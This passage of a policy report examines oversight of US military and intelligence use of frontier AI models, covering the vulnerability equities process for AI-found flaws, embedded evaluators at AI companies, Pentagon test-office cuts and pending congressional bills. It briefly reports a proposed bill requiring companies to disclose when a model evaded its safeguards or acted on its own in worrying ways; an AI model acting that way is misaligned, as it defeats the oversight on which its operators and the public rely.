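4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it every year.

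The board also has options in between. For example, it can limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell allies about it in secret.

The policy was not written with AI in mind, but it covers flaws that AI finds because it applies whenever the government learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known, however it was found. If NSA staff find 500 new flaws with Mythos, all 500 should go through the process, but none should if Anthropic finds them and tells only the software makers, because the government has not learned of them. An agreement with a private partner can restrict what the government may disclose, in which case the agency keeps its own record and reports the flaw directly to the board's chair. That exception could matter a great deal if companies give the NSA their findings under contract.

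A model that searches for flaws in bulk might list 5,000 suspected ones, many of them false alarms, and it is unclear when the government counts as knowing about a flaw listed in a file nobody has read. An agency with a good enough model might also stop stockpiling flaws and instead search a target's software each time it needed a way in. Each discovery would still fall under the policy, but an auditor would have much less to inspect.

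The number of flaws is also a problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws from all sources had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. If the NSA submitted 2,000 flaws in a month and the board spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time meetings.

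A yearly review may also be too slow. For illustration, if there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds a particular flaw, the chance over a year is about 22%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%. Whatever the actual rates, the more people can find a flaw, the less the NSA gains and the more the public risks when the agency keeps it secret.

Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change because a surge of flaws is coming. Daniel knows the process well from his time as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. A sensible change would be to disclose flaws in widely used software automatically after a few weeks, unless an agency persuades the board to keep a particular one secret. The board would then spend its time on the exceptions.

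Disclosure has practical limits too. Microsoft's monthly update in July fixed a record 622 flaws, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and others, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. The government might therefore hold back a minor flaw for a month so that engineers can fix a dangerous one first, but outsiders couldn't distinguish that delay from keeping the flaw for an attack.

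Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could help with the sorting. The administration announced it on July 14 as a joint program with industry, according to FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises about it were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first. A list of unpatched flaws would also be very useful to the NSA's hackers. Companies would have more reason to contribute if a binding rule barred the agency from using their submissions to attack anyone.

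The equities process is a weak basis for such a promise because any administration can change its rules without asking Congress. When the White House published the rules, a critic named Wilson pointed out, "This is policy not law," according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

### Secret results

The government had good reason not to list the flaws that Mythos found in its sensitive systems, but it didn't publish any figures either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many flaws the model found, whether staff already knew about them, or whether an older tool would have found them too. The exercise may have been a great success, but it is only modest evidence for early access.

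Once the government has repaired the systems, it could publish how many flaws the model found, how many were new and how long the repairs took. It could also publish how many AI-found flaws it has kept for its own use. The public could then see whether early access was mostly serving defense, and an adversary would learn little from the totals.

### Ways to keep the jobs apart

A civilian office does not hack foreign networks or buy weapons, so it has less reason to favor a supplier or hide a flaw. CAISI is the obvious candidate to test models. But *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that in May the administration was considering a bigger role for intelligence agencies in assessing them. In June, the administration gave the NSA the decisive judgment. It has also cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

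Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and it would have to put its findings in writing. Congress would separately define what the government may do about a finding, from requiring a patch to temporarily restricting a model. This separation is good because evaluators could report a problem without having to shut the model down. Rasser would also let the agency borrow staff from the NSA. They would bring classified information that some tests need, but they would expect to return to the NSA, which conducts its own hacking operations.

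The White House has reportedly reviewed another design, a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and charges them fees. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this design. An AI version could pay competitive salaries and would sit outside the Pentagon. But the companies it examined would probably fund it, which is why Rasser prefers public money.

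A wall between testers and hackers inside one agency would keep the testers close to the agency's secrets. The NSA had a separate directorate for defense until 2016, when it merged that directorate with its spying operations to help the two work more closely. Under a new wall, hackers could tell testers which techniques foreign spies use, but testers could not tell hackers about an unpatched flaw until the equities process was complete. An inspector could check access logs for leaks. The weak point is the director, who would supervise both sides and could order an exception.

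The AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators as well. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, have employee-like access at the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its arrangements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine how models work.

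| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards, and sometimes in classified settings | Whatever CAISI decides, which is now apparently nothing |
| A walled-off NSA team | Models under review and secret intelligence about threats | Probably very little |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can narrowly redact |
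| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the scope each has agreed with OpenAI | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. OpenAI's power to request delays could also matter if a report is due just before a launch. Still, neither company controls the evaluators' conclusions, so these reports are more credible than a company's own account of its models.

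Embedded evaluators could also help detect the danger that the Pentagon described in court, that a supplier might secretly alter its next model. Someone who can watch the training and read internal messages is more likely to notice this than someone who tests only the finished product. But evaluators would need access to the work on military versions, and neither company has announced such access. Evaluators inside a company also can't watch how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network.

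### What allies and foreign customers may infer

Allies have received inconsistent signals about access. British agencies have said they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, Axios reported. By June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 organizations, including European banks and governments, according to Curry. Later that month, the Commerce Department's letter ended every foreign customer's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

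Early testing does not let the US government read foreign customers' prompts. If a German bank asks Mythos to check its payment software, an NSA analyst with her own account cannot see the request. American authorities can use separate legal powers to demand data from American companies, whether or not anyone tested the model first.

Allies can reasonably infer that the NSA may be searching for flaws in the same commercial software they use. This helps them if the agency reports what it finds, because a patch for Windows protects a hospital in Munich as well as one in Ohio, but it puts them at risk if the agency keeps the flaws secret. Allies also have reason to be suspicious because the CIA secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to foreign governments, including some American allies, for decades. There is no public evidence that the United States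 has done anything similar with an AI model, but a foreign ministry choosing a supplier will want more than an assurance that it hasn't.

Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a proposal to make disclosure a coordinated effort among governments, software makers and the operators of critical infrastructure. The United States could start by promptly warning its allies of serious flaws that its models find in shared software. The allies could then compare those warnings with what their own tools find. If British testers kept finding old flaws that the United States had never mentioned, they would have reason to ask whether the NSA had known about them.

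A sudden loss of access is a separate worry. RUSI describes access to frontier models as fragmented, with developers deciding case by case who gets it, and wants shared standards across the industry. Rasser thinks allies are already looking for ways around the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. He proposes that governments recognize one another's security evaluations, starting with the ten members of an existing international network for AI measurement, so that companies don't have to repeat the same tests in every country. This would not stop Washington from cutting off a model overnight, so a foreign bank that relies on Mythos would still need a backup model.

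## Who can check how the Pentagon uses AI?

The defense secretary employs the people who can best see how the Pentagon uses AI. His test office, lawyers and inspector general can all see classified systems. Congress and its auditors do not answer to him, but they learn about systems mostly from his department. Of these bodies, only Congress can make the Pentagon stop using a model. It has passed several AI reporting requirements since 2023, but the broadest assessment it ordered is not due until 2028.

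### The test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions when ordinary troops operate them instead of the manufacturer's engineers. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers worried that the services were testing their own weapons poorly and telling Congress too little. The office can't cancel a weapon. But a major program normally can't enter full production until the office has reported to Congress on the program's tests, so a bad result is hard to ignore.

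This works better for missiles than for language models. A factory makes a few missiles for testing, then waits for permission to make thousands, but a language model can reach thousands of users the day it is installed. The Pentagon's 2025 AI awards, at up to $200 million each, are also too small to count as major programs. The office can choose to oversee smaller programs, but it appears to have published no test of a commercial language model, in Maven or elsewhere.

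The Pentagon's testing-oversight office also has far fewer people than it did. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). He said the cut would save $300 million a year and that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The military services still run the tests themselves, and former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer, though the office's second opinions might get worse.

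Senator Warren's office (2025) put the staff cut at 74% and the budget cut at almost 80%. The higher staff figure may include contractors. In an October 2025 letter, her office added that the test office had dropped nearly 100 of the 251 programs it oversaw, and that the Pentagon had refused to provide any analysis to justify this.

The best evidence on the effects of the cuts comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, which examined the office after they were made. GAO found that some processes had become simpler, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Such an office would struggle to take on frontier models, which few people anywhere know how to test. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang,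 2026).

### Lawyers and the inspector general

Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, review new weapons and advise commanders on individual strikes. A lawyer can warn a commander that a strike would be unlawful, and a commander who goes ahead risks prosecution, but the commander still decides. The lawyer also depends on the facts in the target file. If the file labels a school as a military building, even a careful lawyer might judge the strike lawful.

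Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks." Their successors may hesitate to object. Legal advice is confidential, so the public does not know whether any military lawyer has opposed a use of a commercial model.

The inspector general can audit almost any part of the department and publish the results, but can only recommend changes. By law, the secretary can block an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though both officials must then report this to Congress. The secretary could use that power to block inquiries into much of what people want to know about Maven.

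The Pentagon inspector general's office can still publicly fault a defense secretary. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by using his personal phone to send details of a planned strike in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. He declined an interview and handed over only a few messages, so investigators relied on the copies *The Atlantic* had published. The office's June 2026 AI review follows up on old recommendations and does not examine particular strikes.

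### Congress and its auditors

GAO has a legal right to most agency records, and it has staff with security clearances. It can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which limits what it can learn about the NSA. Its AI reports in 2026 covered management and purchasing. Like the inspector general, it can only recommend changes.

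The armed services committees have much more power. They write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon, and they can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and restrict spending. The intelligence committees oversee spying, and the law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed." Either set of committees might claim oversight of the NSA's use of Mythos, depending on whether the agency is collecting intelligence or supporting a military operation.

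According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress has gradually required more reporting on autonomous weapons. Since the fiscal 2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act also requires the Pentagon to report yearly, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But these rules probably don't cover Maven, because its software recommends a target and an officer approves it.

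When the Pentagon withholds information, the committees often try to limit its travel budgets. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill, has one section limiting travel money for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and two more for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds. Losing travel money is annoying but doesn't affect military operations. Despite the threat, the Pentagon had not provided the Minab findings by late November.

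### The press

Reporters have no security clearances and can't stop the Pentagon from using AI, but much of the public record on military AI comes from them. The Intercept had to sue to get the contract documents it reported on, and Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry relied on people who took part in it. In October 2025 most major news organizations gave up their Pentagon badges rather than accept new restrictions on their reporting.

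Anonymous sources are a weak check, and press accounts still conflict on whether Claude suggested targets in Iran. If logs exist, an auditor with access to them could probably settle the question in a week.

### What the law already requires

The fiscal 2026 defense act became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The table lists the provisions most relevant to oversight.

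| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defense committees in writing when it waives Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1513 | Write security standards for AI, covering threats such as data poisoning and insiders, and apply them to contractors | Progress update by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Develop a standard way to assess AI models, then assess every major AI system | Method by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
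| 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, and report to Congress | Report by January 31, 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general check on the models, but the Pentagon will write the standard and assess itself against it, and Congress set no minimum level of performance. The timetable is also slow for a department that wants new models within 30 days of their release. By January 2028, the Pentagon will probably have replaced every model it uses now.

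A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year and is no longer in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a planning tool for 60 people in a highly secret program would not, even though its mistakes could be far more serious. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess systems like the planning tool.

They also found no public sign by June 30 that the senior officials' committee existed, although it was due by April 1. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on it.

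### What Congress might add for fiscal 2027

The fiscal 2027 act is still a bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. Both must pass the same text before President Trump can sign it.

The negotiators started from two different drafts. The Senate committee's version would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer change those parts alone. As Liang describes, it would also add requirements that an inspector could check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it off, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Testing whether an off switch works is much easier than determining whether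 an officer used an "appropriate" level of judgment.

The draft would have the test office check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, so a model could still rank targets for the person who makes that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the wider ban in her own bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). Liang also notes that the draft's protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

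The House committee approved a less detailed version in June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Trump's June 5 memorandum gave the Pentagon only 90 days to rewrite the directive. The House bill would also create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported.

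The full House passed its bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill because of the Iran war and the bill's total cost, so the committee's stricter AI rules went into the negotiations without a full Senate vote. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. But Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from either draft.

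The December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Another section covers regional test hubs, which the House Armed Services Committee had proposed so that the services could use civilian and university test sites. Neither section would by itself restore the staff the test office has lost.

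### The October bill on commercial models

In October 2026, Banks and Gillibrand proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill could cover all four companies that won awards in 2025 if an award's ceiling, not just the money spent, counts toward the $100 million.

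The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would then have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report any case where a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways. Every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

Companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, counted from when the company discovers that the problem is "material." A company that took a month to reach that conclusion could report in week five and still comply. The secretary would issue security guidance, but it would be voluntary, so a company could keep its contract without following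 it.

These reports would help with the problem of developers keeping quiet about faults they find in their agents. Banks told Vincent that he wants to give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats, and Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails." The required reports fit his aim better than hers, because the Pentagon would learn about its suppliers from them, but outsiders would not learn how the Pentagon uses what it buys.

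The bill is not law. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described insider-threat reporting as legislation he had worked on in the defense act, so the idea may advance through that act. Unless it passes, the bill expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Three bills on frontier AI

The same deadline applies to the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI in general. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals mainly set rules for developers and would affect military use only indirectly.

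| Proposal | What it would do about developers and release | Possible effect on military use |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A second opinion on models the Pentagon plans to buy |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Little, if a version made only for the military does not count as released |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators might see military versions in training, and victims might try to sue the developer |

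The July text of the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), concerns AI "in interstate and foreign commerce." Commerce includes a sale to the Pentagon but not an officer's decision to strike a building. Victims of a strike would also have trouble suing under the SAFE AI draft, because American courts often protect military contractors from such suits.

Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, introduced a separate proposal on military AI in the summer. The split is reasonable because a Commerce Department regulator would know little about targeting. But if the MONITOR Act passed without the military proposal, the public could believe that Congress had dealt with military AI too.

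### The UN talks

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

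The conference works by consensus, so either country can hold up a text it dislikes. Even a binding text might not cover software that recommends targets to a person. The treaty behind the talks, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has no inspectors who could examine a classified network. Agreed definitions could still help, because an ally could refuse to join an operation that violated them.

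### Would outside checks slow the military?

Hegseth's January memo ranks delay as a greater danger than imperfect models, and that is a reasonable view in wartime. If a new model finds mobile launchers faster, people could die while the military waits two months for an outside review. Detailed reports could also leak, and an enemy who learned which signs Maven looks for could disguise its launchers. Writing the reports takes officers' time away from other work.

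Congress already uses secret reporting to handle similar problems. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, so the requirement doesn't delay the operation. It must normally notify them 30 days before starting a special access program, the category for its most secret programs. Section 1061 requires a waiver notice to be unclassified but allows a classified annex, so the public could learn of a waiver without learning how the weapon works.

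This largely addresses the concern about exposing methods, provided the committees keep secrets. It does less to reduce delay, because a serious test before use takes time whether or not the results are secret. The Pentagon could keep using the old model during the test, as long as that model is safe enough.

Secret reporting also has a poor record of informing the public. The intelligence committees knew for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but Senator Ron Wyden could only hint at his objections until Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the Pentagon to publish totals, such as the number of AI incidents each year, while keeping the details classified.

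### What outsiders cannot find out

Congress could subpoena most of the following information. Reporters, researchers and the families of people killed in a strike have no such power, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records:

- what Claude received and answered inside Maven on the first day of the Iran war
- how often officers reject Maven's recommendations, and how long they spend on each one
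- how ChatGPT and Grok scored on the tests they took before they replaced Claude
- who can block a request under each company's contract for classified networks
- whether any agency has used a commercial model to analyze bulk data about Americans
- how many software flaws the NSA has found with AI and kept for its own use

Even a subpoena can't recover prompts and answers that nobody saved.
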